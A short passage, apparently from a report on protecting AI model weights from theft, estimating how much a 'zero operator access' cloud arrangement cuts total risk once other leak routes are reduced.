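Zero operator access therefore removes the largest share of the risk for a developer that has already restricted its own staff, secured its software and tracked down its spare copies. If such a developer cut the risk from each of the other three routes in the example to 0.2%, the total risk would be about 1.6%, and the cloud insider would account for most of it. Zero operator access would then reduce the total to about 0.7%.
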